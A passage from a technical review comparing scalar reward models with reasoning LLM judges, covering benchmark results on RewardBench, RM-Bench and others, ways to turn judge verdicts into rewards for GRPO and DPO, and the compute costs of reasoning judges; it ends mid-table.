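- **RMB** covers 49 everyday scenarios for helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses both pairs and longer lists in which the best answer must beat all the others.

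The chance level also depends on how the test handles the order of the two responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists a JudgeBench score of 42.0% for the 8-billion-parameter J1. That score counts only the pairs J1 got right in both orders, so its chance level is 25%, compared with 50% for the scalar models in the same table.

### What the developers report

Chen and colleagues report that RM-R1 beats much larger models by up to 4.9% on the average of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Their best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5. GPT-4o averaged 77.7, which is 3.8 points lower, and that gap is 4.9% of GPT-4o's score. INF-ORM, the strongest scalar model in the comparison, averaged 78.8, 2.7 points below RM-R1.

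That lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scored 83.9 and INF-ORM 70.9. INF-ORM was ahead on the other two benchmarks, by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RMB. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list a higher RM-Bench score for INF-ORM, 75.4, which would cut RM-R1's average lead to 1.2 points. The two papers differ even more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 61.0 in one and 74.5 in the other, although they may have used different releases or prompts.

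Hong and colleagues claim that Think-RM improves on both a scalar model and a generative judge that writes short rationales by 8% on RM-Bench. Its measured lead is 6.8 points over the scalar model and 7.3 to 7.6 points over two versions of the generative judge. These leads are based on average scores that give more weight to categories with more questions, while Chen and colleagues weight the categories equally. With equal weights, Think-RM's score falls from 75.1 to 71.2, and its lead over the scalar model falls from 6.8 to 5.5 points.

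*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on RM-Bench. When the model votes over 16 analyses of each pair, it scores 10.1 points higher than a scalar model and 6.9 points higher than a direct judge. With a single analysis, the gains are 9.7 and 6.5 points.

GRAM-R² is a reasoning judge trained without reinforcement learning. Its developers first trained a helper model to explain why a given label is correct, using 40,500 comparisons with human explanations. The helper then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs, and the judge learned to reason from them. Finally, the judge labelled 1.5 million new pairs, the helper explained those labels, and the judge trained on the results. The large gain therefore shows that a judge can learn useful reasoning by imitation, but it provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

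### The same base model and the same data

RM-R1 and INF-ORM differ in base model, size and training data, and any of these could contribute to the gap between them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues show how much the base model alone can matter. They trained two scalar models of about 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million pairs. The one built on Llama 3.1 scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, and the one built on Qwen3 scored 82.6.

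Four papers include a better-controlled comparison. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same preference data. One learned to output only the verdict, and the other was trained with the full RM-R1 recipe.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
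| Full RM-R1 recipe, all data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Verdict only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Imitated analyses, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

The comparison on all the data varies both reasoning and training method, because the direct judge was trained by imitation and RM-R1 mostly by reinforcement learning. The smaller comparison is cleaner, since both judges were trained by imitation on the same pairs and only the reasoning judge was also trained on written analyses. The reasoning judge still has an advantage, because o3 and Claude wrote those analyses.

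Surprisingly, the largest gains are on RMB, which consists of everyday requests and safety questions. This may be because training on verdicts alone taught the direct judge patterns that work on some datasets but not others. When it was trained on more data, its RMB score fell by a point while its scores on the other two benchmarks rose. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from the team that compiled most of RM-R1's training pairs, is similarly uneven, scoring 93.8 on RewardBench and 60.2 on RMB. Writing an analysis may help a judge keep using what it learned before reward-model training, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

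*Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reasoning judges with direct judges, which answer without writing an analysis. The two kinds of judge use the same base models and training data. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 91.2 on RewardBench and the direct judge scored 90.4. With 7 billion, the scores were 82.2 and 80.2. The direct judges may have started at a disadvantage because both base models had already learned to write long analyses.

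Hong and colleagues trained all their judges from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 6,000 pairs. Besides its lead on RM-Bench, Think-RM beat the scalar model by 8.3 points on RewardBench, but by only 1.4 on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences more like the training data. With so few training pairs, a scalar model may learn too little to judge answers to unfamiliar questions well. Think-RM also learned to imitate analyses written by QwQ-32B, a much larger model.

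The generative judges in the same study help to separate the effect of that teacher from the effect of long reasoning. On RM-Bench, a judge that imitated QwQ's brief explanations scored 67.5 with about 400 tokens per explanation. Voting over 16 explanations raised its score only to 68.6 and took more than 6,000 tokens per pair. A judge that imitated QwQ's full reasoning scored 75.2 with a single analysis of about 3,200 tokens.

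Reinforcement learning then left Think-RM's accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged at 75.1, but it shortened the analyses by 44%, which reduced the compute needed to run the judge. It raised the RewardBench score by 0.9 points. Most of Think-RM's advantage on these two tests therefore came from imitation. On the validation set that matched its training data, however, reinforcement learning added 6.7 points.

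### Where reasoning helps

If reasoning helps because it lets the judge work out the answer, the gains should be largest on questions that have a definite answer. The controlled comparisons mostly fit that prediction. The table shows how many points each reasoning judge gained over its baseline.

| Judge and baseline | Test | Chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-RM 8B, scalar model | RM-Bench | +5.3 | +3.2 | +12.8 maths, +0.8 code | +6.8 |
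| GRAM-R² 8B, direct judge | RM-Bench | +1.2 | – | +8.7 maths | +6.5 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B, direct judge | RewardBench | +1.7 | −4.8 | +10.5 combined | +2.0 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B, direct judge | RewardBench | −1.4 | +1.2 | +7.4 combined | +0.8 |

The GRAM-R² comparison is less strict than the others because GRAM-R² trained on unlabelled pairs in addition to the labelled pairs that both judges used. On JudgeBench, it scored 14.3 points higher than the direct judge on reasoning questions and 0.1 points higher on knowledge questions.

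On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model scored 4.0 points below its direct counterpart. The gap is about 18 of 456 pairs and may be due to chance, but the result shows no sign of a benefit.

OpenAI's o3-mini also scores higher on JudgeBench when a user sets it to reason for longer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list its scores at three levels of effort. From the lowest to the highest, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions and from 83.3% to 100% on code, though the benchmark has only 42 code pairs. Longer reasoning can uncover a mistake in a proof or a program, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and accuracy on knowledge questions rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%.

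A judge also has to be capable enough for its reasoning to help. Think-RM scored 54.7% on RM-Bench's code questions, barely better than guessing. The RM-R1 models built on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models scored 56.2% on code with 7 billion parameters, 69.5% with 14 billion and 74.1% with 32 billion. Even the smallest scored 83.9% in maths. Chen and colleagues also found that their training improved larger models more, and that a 14-billion-parameter judge became more accurate as they raised its output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

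Reasoning judges also seem less swayed by style. On RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the best RM-R1 model scored 2.3 points below INF-ORM, but on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style, it scored 76.7%, which was 31.9 points above INF-ORM. A judge that has solved the problem has less need to rely on style. However, these two models differ in much besides reasoning, and scalar models can also learn to be less swayed by style.

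### Scalar models with better data

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of scalar models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues focused on the preference data. Human annotators checked labels using search engines, language models and, for code, execution. The developers trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and searched a large public pool for similar ones. A group of language models then labelled these new pairs, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, an automatic filter extended the collection to 26 million pairs.

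The 8-billion-parameter Llama version outscored every reasoning judge on the first three benchmarks in this table wherever a comparison is available:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9–75.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | – | – |
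| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 78.8 | – |
| J1 70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 60.0 | – |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | Reasoning | 91.2 | 73.1 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Think-RM 8B | Reasoning | 86.4 | 75.1 | – | – | – |
| GRAM-R² 8B | Reasoning | – | 85.7 | – | 81.0 | – |

An experimental version scored higher, with 96.0 on RM-Bench and 86.5 on RewardBench 2. Its training data also included pairs that the developers' filter had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. These are the highest scores on the two benchmarks in any of the papers discussed here, but they date from July 2025, so newer models may have passed them.

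The previous Skywork model of the same size also started from Llama 3.1 8B but was trained on only 80,000 preference pairs. It scored 64.7 on RM-Bench, 28 points below its successor. On the hard style comparisons, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5% between the two versions. That improvement is several times the average gain from reasoning in any of the controlled comparisons.

The gain depended on the quality of the data as well as the quantity. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the seed model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of annotation methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had guidelines and outside tools raised it by 3.2 points.

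These results show that a scalar model can do well on difficult comparisons. They don't show whether reasoning would add anything, because none of these papers trained a reasoning judge on the same 26 million pairs. The labels also came partly from careful deliberation, by annotators who looked things up and by language models that voted over several judgements. The scalar model may have learned to reproduce the results of that deliberation in a single step.

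For the GRAM-R² comparison, Wang and colleagues took several JudgeBench scores from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper but did not include that paper's reward models as baselines. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model has the same base model as GRAM-R² and scored 7.1 points higher on RM-Bench, though 1.0 point lower on JudgeBench.

Reasoning models keep an advantage on some of the hardest questions. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 86.2% on JudgeBench, against 83.4% for the experimental Skywork model. It led by 14 points on code and 11 on reasoning, but trailed by 12 on knowledge. o3-mini is a general-purpose model that was only prompted to judge, so this result reflects its overall ability and provides little evidence about the value of training a judge.

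### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Creative writing is a good area for testing the limits of reasoning because there is nothing to calculate. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

Upvotes are a crude measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues tried to remove the most obvious distortions. They required the winner to have appeared later than the loser, so it could not have won just by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. They prepared the 43,827 training pairs in the same way.

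The best scalar model and the best direct judge each agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs. A judge that reasoned first reached 72%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% with only a prompt. The six-point gap between the reasoning judge and the two best models is far too large to be chance on a test of this size.

Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when a judge evaluates stories. They read 50 pairs of stories themselves and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while losers felt dry or confusing. A judge's analysis can cover plot, pacing and character development but miss the humor. Verdicts were more often correct when the analysis discussed the plot, but most other features of the analyses had little relation to accuracy.

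The training method may also explain the result. The reasoning judge learned to imitate rationales from GPT-4.1, while the direct judge learned from the votes. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek agreed with those votes only about 70% of the time. *LitBench* therefore shows that imitating another model's reasoning can make a judge worse, but it did not test reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning was far better than distillation at teaching a small judge to match labels on stories, though those labels came from another model.

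### Saturation and overlap with training data

RewardBench has little room left to distinguish good judges. Before any training as a judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already scored 95.8% on the ordinary chat questions, getting about 15 of 358 pairs wrong. A method that improves judgement in general could raise that score only slightly, and a one-point drop means only three or four more mistakes.

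High scores on RewardBench are also a poor guide to performance on other tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently bring higher scores on newer benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The number of models with high scores is therefore weak evidence of independent progress.

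A judge can also score well because its training data resemble the test. Most older benchmarks take their prompts from existing public evaluations. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 partly on problems from the MATH dataset, and PPE includes questions from MATH. According to figures in *Reward Reasoning Model*, the 8-billion-parameter J1, voting over 32 samples, scored 13.7 points higher than its base model on the MATH questions and 4.3 points higher on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Some of the larger gain may come from practice on the same kind of problem, even if no question appears in both the training and test sets.

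Preference data can contain shortcuts too. Chen and colleagues found one in the Skywork set of 80,000 pairs, in a portion that made up about 30% of the data and mostly covered maths and code. Every rejected answer in that portion contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked, so a model could get those pairs right by looking only for the marker. Chen and colleagues removed the whole portion before training RM-R1. If developers leave such data in, a comparison between a scalar model and a reasoning judge may partly measure which one learns the shortcut faster.

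RewardBench 2 offers some protection against overlap because about 70% of its prompts come from previously unpublished conversations. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and found no matches. Skywork-Reward-V2's lead on this benchmark is therefore harder to attribute to familiar questions than its lead on RM-Bench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list no RewardBench 2 scores for RM-R1, J1 or DeepSeek-GRM, so these reasoning judges have yet to be compared with the strongest scalar models on the benchmark best protected against overlap.

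## How does a judge's verdict become a reward, and what does it cost?

A benchmark only tests whether a judge ranks the better answer first. GRPO needs a number for every answer in a group, and DPO needs a winner and a loser. Developers can turn a judge's text into these inputs in several ways, which differ in how much of the verdict they keep and how many times the judge has to run.

### Expected scores

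A pointwise judge already outputs a number, but whole numbers from 0 to 9 produce many ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Liu and colleagues therefore use the *expected score*. The judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability $p(x)$ to each score $x$ it could write next, and the expected score is

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x).$$

Suppose the judge assigns one answer a probability of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8. The expected score is 7.1. For a second answer it assigns 0.4 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.1 to 8, so the expected score is 6.7. Taking the most likely score would give both answers a 7. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes this as a loss of information, because very different distributions become the same number.

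Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost by keeping only a judge's most likely score. When judges scored answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning, this method tied 35% of the pairs in RewardBench for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for GPT-4o. On those tied pairs, the expected score was 69% and 72% accurate, so the probabilities of the other scores carried useful information. A finer scale helped less. With scores up to 99, Llama still tied 24% of pairs and GPT-4o tied 20%, presumably because models use only a few of the available numbers.

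When a judge reasons before scoring, these probabilities mostly measure whether the score follows from the analysis, not whether the analysis is right. Once an analysis has ended with "a solid answer with one factual slip, so 7", the next token is almost certain to be a 7. A second analysis of the same answer might miss the slip and make a 9 just as certain. The judge's real uncertainty is in the difference between the two analyses, so it can't be measured from either one alone.

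Wang and colleagues saw this narrowing when they asked judges for a brief explanation before the score. The standard deviation of the score distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. The gain in Llama's RewardBench accuracy from using the expected score instead of the most likely score was 7.1 points without an explanation, but only 3.1 with one. The study did not include judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason about verdicts, whose long analyses may narrow the distribution further.

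GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so four answers at 7.1 and four at 7.0 lead to the same update as four at 9 and four at 2. In the first group, the update depends entirely on a difference of 0.1 that may come from how the judge happened to phrase one analysis. Averaging over many analyses makes such small differences more meaningful, but checking each maths solution 32 times, as Zhang and colleagues did, takes 32 times the compute.

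### Win rates, pairs and tournaments

A pairwise judge compares answers without scoring them, so developers have to compute each answer's score from the comparisons. The simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats. If four answers have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

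Those advantages are the same whether the four answers differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. A pairwise judge that has to name a winner always ranks something first, so the policy learns from noise when the answers are equally good. A pointwise judge can avoid this by rating them all equal. The win rate also can't measure progress, because its average is always one half when every comparison has one winner. Liu and colleagues instead tracked their policy by comparing its answers with a fixed set from GPT-4o.

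Comparisons can also contradict each other. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each answer wins once, so all three get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group.

*Reward Reasoning Model* gives each answer an Elo rating, as in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one answer beats the other, using the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Ratings are useful when answers have not all faced the same opponents, because a win over a strong answer counts for more. For policy training, the developers sampled eight answers and matched each with four random opponents, which makes 32 comparisons. That is more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once in one order. If the draws were independent, random matching also missed about five of the 28 pairs on average and repeated others.

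For best-of-n, the same judge can run a *knockout tournament*. It compares answers in random pairs and the winners advance, so n answers need n − 1 comparisons. For 32 answers, that is 31 comparisons, against 496 for every pair. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If the best answer beats any rival 90% of the time, it wins a three-round tournament of eight answers 73% of the time and a five-round tournament of 32 only 59% of the time. In practice the loss in accuracy can be small, because the answer that beats it may also be correct. When the 32-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 90.0% of the time by knockout and 90.3% by Elo ratings.

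DPO needs the least conversion because it trains on pairs directly. Raychev and colleagues sample two answers to each prompt, have the judge compare them in both orders, and drop the pair if the two verdicts contradict each other. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so they still keep a pair with one readable verdict. This filter removes many verdicts that depend only on the order of the answers, but it also changes the training data, because the judge probably contradicts itself most often on close pairs. DPO also ignores how much better the winning answer was, except through the policy's own probabilities.

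The table gives the number of times the judge must run for eight answers, with one analysis each time.

| Method | Judge calls | What the policy or user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 8 | A score for each answer |
| Knockout | 7 | One winner |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | A win rate or rating for each answer |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | The same, with less order bias |
| Four random opponents each | 32 | A rating for each answer |
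| Online DPO, four prompts with two answers each | 8 | Up to four winners and losers |

The gap between the number of pointwise and pairwise calls grows with group size. Scoring 16 answers individually takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. Online DPO avoids this growth because it compares only two answers per prompt.

### Think-RM's pairwise training

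Hong and colleagues object to converting comparisons into points at all. Their judge outputs preferences, standard RLHF expects a separate score for each answer, and they see recovering those scores as an unnecessary step. Their alternative starts from an identity. An answer's reward minus the group mean equals the average of its differences from every answer in the group:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i - r_j).$$

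The standard deviation can also be written using only differences. GRPO therefore never needs the rewards themselves, and Hong and colleagues replace each difference $r_i - r_j$ with $d_{ij}$, the strength of the judge's preference for answer $i$ over answer $j$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}.$$

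For example, a judge might compare four answers, A to D, and rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Suppose it prefers A to B by 1, A to C by 2, A to D by 3, B to C by 1, B to D by 2, and C to D by 1. Adding the strengths of each answer's wins and subtracting those of its losses gives totals of 6, 2, −2 and −6. Dividing these by their standard deviation, 5.16, gives advantages of +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Ordinary GRPO would give the same advantages for scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 if it used the same formula for the standard deviation.

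Now suppose the judge contradicts itself and prefers D to A by 1. The sums become 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the advantages are ±0.5. Ordinary GRPO, using these sums as points, would give advantages of ±0.87 because it rescales the sums by their own spread. Hong and colleagues' denominator uses the individual comparisons, which do not cancel, so a group with contradictory verdicts has less influence on the policy. This is an advantage of the method, but a narrower one than "no conversion" suggests, because the sum over opponents is itself a score and only the scaling differs.

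The version of Think-RM that only names a winner does not rate how much better the winner is, so Hong and colleagues divide each verdict by the length of its analysis. They reason that a longer analysis often means a closer call. A verdict reached in 500 tokens counts twice as much as one reached in 1,000. Length is a rough measure of doubt, since an analysis may also be long because the answers are long or the maths takes many steps.

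The method runs the judge once per pair and sets $d_{ji} = -d_{ij}$, so any order bias stays in the reward. To limit computation, Hong and colleagues reduced the group from the eight answers used to train the judge to four, which cuts the comparisons from 28 to six. Their policies did better than one trained on points from a scalar model, but the kind of reward model and the training method both differed, so we can't tell how much avoiding conversion contributed.

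### Voting over several analyses

Developers can run a judge several times on the same pair and take the majority verdict. This can correct mistakes that vary from one analysis to the next, but not a misreading that the judge repeats every time. If a judge is right in 60% of its analyses of a pair, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

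The measured gains from voting are mostly small. For Hong and colleagues' judge with short explanations, 16 votes raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.3% on RewardBench and from 72.0% to 72.2% on HelpSteer3, using about 15 times as many tokens. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, 16 votes added 2.6 points on RewardBench for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.7 for the 32-billion one. Voting helped the larger judge more when it had to find a correct answer among 32 through a knockout, where five votes per comparison raised its success rate from 77.4% to 79.7%. This may be because a knockout has several rounds, and a chance error in any of them can eliminate a correct answer.

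Raychev and colleagues tried 5 and 16 votes, saw modest gains on their fixed test pairs, and used a single analysis per order when they trained policies. In the MATH experiment, voting also narrowed the gap between the knockout and the Elo-rated tournament, which takes more comparisons. With eight votes per comparison, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.4% with the knockout and 90.5% with Elo ratings. The knockout then needed 56 judge runs, twice as many as comparing every pair once without voting, which scored only 0.1 points lower.

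### What a reasoning judge costs to run

A direct judge's verdict takes only a few tokens, but a reasoning judge may write more than the policy did. Liu and colleagues allowed their policies up to 2,048 tokens per answer and their judges up to 4,096 tokens per analysis. They used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy and another four to serve the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

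Their 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per analysis. It judged more than a million answers in one policy run, producing over a billion tokens of reasoning that users never see. If the serving machines had the same GPUs as the others, serving the judge took about 3,840 GPU-hours. Training it took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours by the timings Liu and colleagues give, not counting data labelling. Serving the judge for a single policy run would then have taken at least twice as many GPU-hours as training it.

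Shorter analyses are cheaper but less accurate. Liu and colleagues also trained judges on analyses that gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge, had written at lower reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per analysis | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. Moving from low to medium effort uses 157 more tokens and raises agreement by 6.1 points, while moving from medium to high uses another 781 tokens and raises it by 3.4. Medium effort looks more efficient on this test, although the judges' value in policy training turned out to depend more on effort than one would expect from these figures.

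Liu and colleagues report that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. Groups of eight answers need 3.5 times as many calls if the judge compares each pair once and seven times as many if it compares each pair in both orders. Each call also takes somewhat longer because the judge processes two answers instead of one. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take about a month, so they kept their pairwise experiments small. They also limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while their direct judges went up to 14 billion.

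### Reasoning only on difficult cases

Many verdicts are easy, so a judge can save computation by skipping the analysis when it isn't needed, but it is hard to know when that is. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer five times without reasoning, using varied sampling settings. If at least four answers agree, the model returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several analyses, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

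On problems from the MATH dataset, 58% of cases needed no written reasoning. Xue and colleagues say that this cut the average response time by 62% and computation by 49%, but the results of their ablation show smaller savings:

| 14-billion-parameter model on MATH | Accuracy | Computation (trillion operations) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only when answers disagree | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 s |
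| Reasoning every time | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 s |

Computation fell by 33%, from 23.4 to 15.7, and time fell by 35%. The 49% figure seems to describe the same change in reverse, as an increase from 15.7 to 23.4. A saving of a third is still useful, and accuracy also rose by 3.2 points. Xue and colleagues attribute that gain to avoiding the errors that reasoning introduces into easy problems.

It is unclear how much of the savings would carry over to policy training. The eight answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy and are often close in quality, so a judge's quick verdicts may disagree more often, which would reduce the savings. Verdicts can also agree because the judge makes the same mistake each time. If a judge always favors answers that contain a flattering phrase, its five quick verdicts will agree and it will never reason about the answer.

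*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. An 8-billion-parameter model compares each pair without generating text, and only the pairs where its comparison is uncertain go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines direct comparison and reasoning in one model, which can switch to reasoning without reprocessing the prompt.

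Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a weaker reward model may be uncertain about a pair of answers. The answers may be so close that people would disagree, in which case a stronger judge adds little. A stronger judge can help if the model is uncertain because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. Their method estimates this second kind of uncertainty from how far the pair lies from the training data, and calls DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger judge when the estimate passes a threshold.

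| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench accuracy | Time | RM-Bench accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 68.0% | 518 s |
| The most uncertain 24–27% | 90.6% | 540 s | 76.6% | 2,200 s |
| The most uncertain 43–44% | 91.6% | 609 s | 81.9% | 3,007 s |
| A random 43–44% | 89.1% | 541 s | 77.1% | 2,615 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, a little over half the time yielded 86% of the improvement. On RM-Bench, about the same share of the time yielded 69%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, so measuring the saving by the number of calls slightly overstates it. The times also depend on the setup, since DeepSeek-R1 ran on a remote service that accepted 200 requests a minute.

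The shortcut loses the most accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which test whether a judge can avoid being swayed by style. DeepSeek-R1 alone got 78.9% of these right, while the combination that sent it 44% of calls got 65.3%. The weaker model must have been confident about many pairs that it got wrong, so those pairs never reached DeepSeek-R1.

To get rewards from the two models together, Xu and colleagues put both outputs on one scale. The smaller model gives a difference in log-odds. They treat a verdict from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning judge, as nearly certain and assign it a large fixed difference, or zero if it declares a tie. A narrow preference from the judge therefore counts as much as an overwhelming one. An answer's advantage is its average difference from the others in its group, much as in Think-RM but without dividing by a standard deviation.

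In policy training, they used groups of four and sent at most 18.3% of comparisons, about 21,000, to DeepSeek-R1. The resulting policy scored slightly higher than one trained with the weaker model alone. They did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, which they considered too slow, so the experiment does not show how much reward quality was lost by sending it only some of the pairs. The weaker model's confident mistakes are a particular risk because a policy can exploit them without triggering a call to DeepSeek-R1.

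## What did developers find when they used their own judges?

Developers report that their reasoning judges choose better answers than scalar models in maths, science and code, and that policies improve when they learn from the judges' verdicts. Most of these experiments can't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the judges also differ in size, base model or training data. In the closest comparison in policy training, Hong and colleagues built their judges from the same model and the same preference pairs. Judges with long reasoning produced policies no better than those from judges with short explanations, after correction for answer length.

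### Choosing among sampled answers

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the developers gave each judge the same 32 answers to every question, taken from the PPE benchmark, and counted how often it chose a correct one. The questions, which all have answer keys, came from MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B, scalar | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
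| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% | 56.0% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% | 66.8% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% | 77.4% |

The largest gain is in maths, as it was on the benchmarks, but the baselines were weak. On pairs of answers from the same three sources, the Skywork model was right only 48.6% of the time, so its choices here were probably little better than random. GPT-4o was prompted to name the best answer from a list, while the reasoning judges made 31 separate comparisons in a knockout.

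This test didn't include the direct judges that the developers had also trained on the same data, or the DeepSeek-distilled models that their judges started from. The 7-billion-parameter judge chose a correct solution to 82% of the MATH problems without having trained on the developers' 180,000 pairs with checked answers, so much of that skill may have come from its starting model.

Wang and colleagues used better baselines for GRAM-R², the judge that learned to reason by imitation. They compared it with a scalar model and a direct judge built from the same Llama model and the same labelled pairs, and let each choose from up to about 30 answers. They report that as the number of answers grew, GRAM-R² kept choosing well, while an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model made significantly worse choices on MBPP Plus, a set of short Python problems. This decline is the overoptimization that Gao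 and colleagues described. As on the benchmarks, GRAM-R² had extra training pairs, so the comparison with its two baselines is an imperfect test of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also describe a simple way to search a list with a pairwise judge, which compares the best answer so far with the next one until the list ends. This takes n − 1 comparisons for n answers, the same as a knockout, but is more vulnerable to judging errors. If the judge prefers the best answer to any rival 90% of the time, the best of 32 answers is chosen only 27% of the time on average, against 59% in a knockout. An answer at the top of the list has to win 31 comparisons in a row to be chosen. They also tried divide-and-conquer versions, which reduce this problem.

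### Sampling more judgements

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM by sampling more judgements of the same answers, rather than more answers as in best-of-n. On RewardBench, a vote over 32 judgements from their 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter model. They got their best results from eight judgements by adding a *meta reward model*, which rates the judgements to guide the vote.

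The larger judge has 25 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. If all judgements are equally long, 32 from the smaller judge therefore take about 23 times as much computation as one from the larger. The smaller judge may still be worth using because it needs less memory.

The gains were also modest on harder material. According to *Reward Reasoning Model*, Gemma 2 27B, the model DeepSeek-GRM started from, was right on 61.5% of PPE's pairs from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.6% with 32 votes, and 65.0% with the meta reward model as well.

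### Majority voting as the standard to beat

When a question has a short final answer, developers can sample several solutions and choose the most common answer without using a judge. A judge is worth using on such questions only if it is more accurate than this vote, preferably when both methods use the same amount of computation.

The MATH experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model* includes such a comparison, though with equal numbers of solutions rather than equal computation. The developers compared knockouts with a majority vote over the same eight solutions, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and with two Qwen process reward models, which score every step of a solution without writing an analysis.

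| Method | Accuracy | Judge runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
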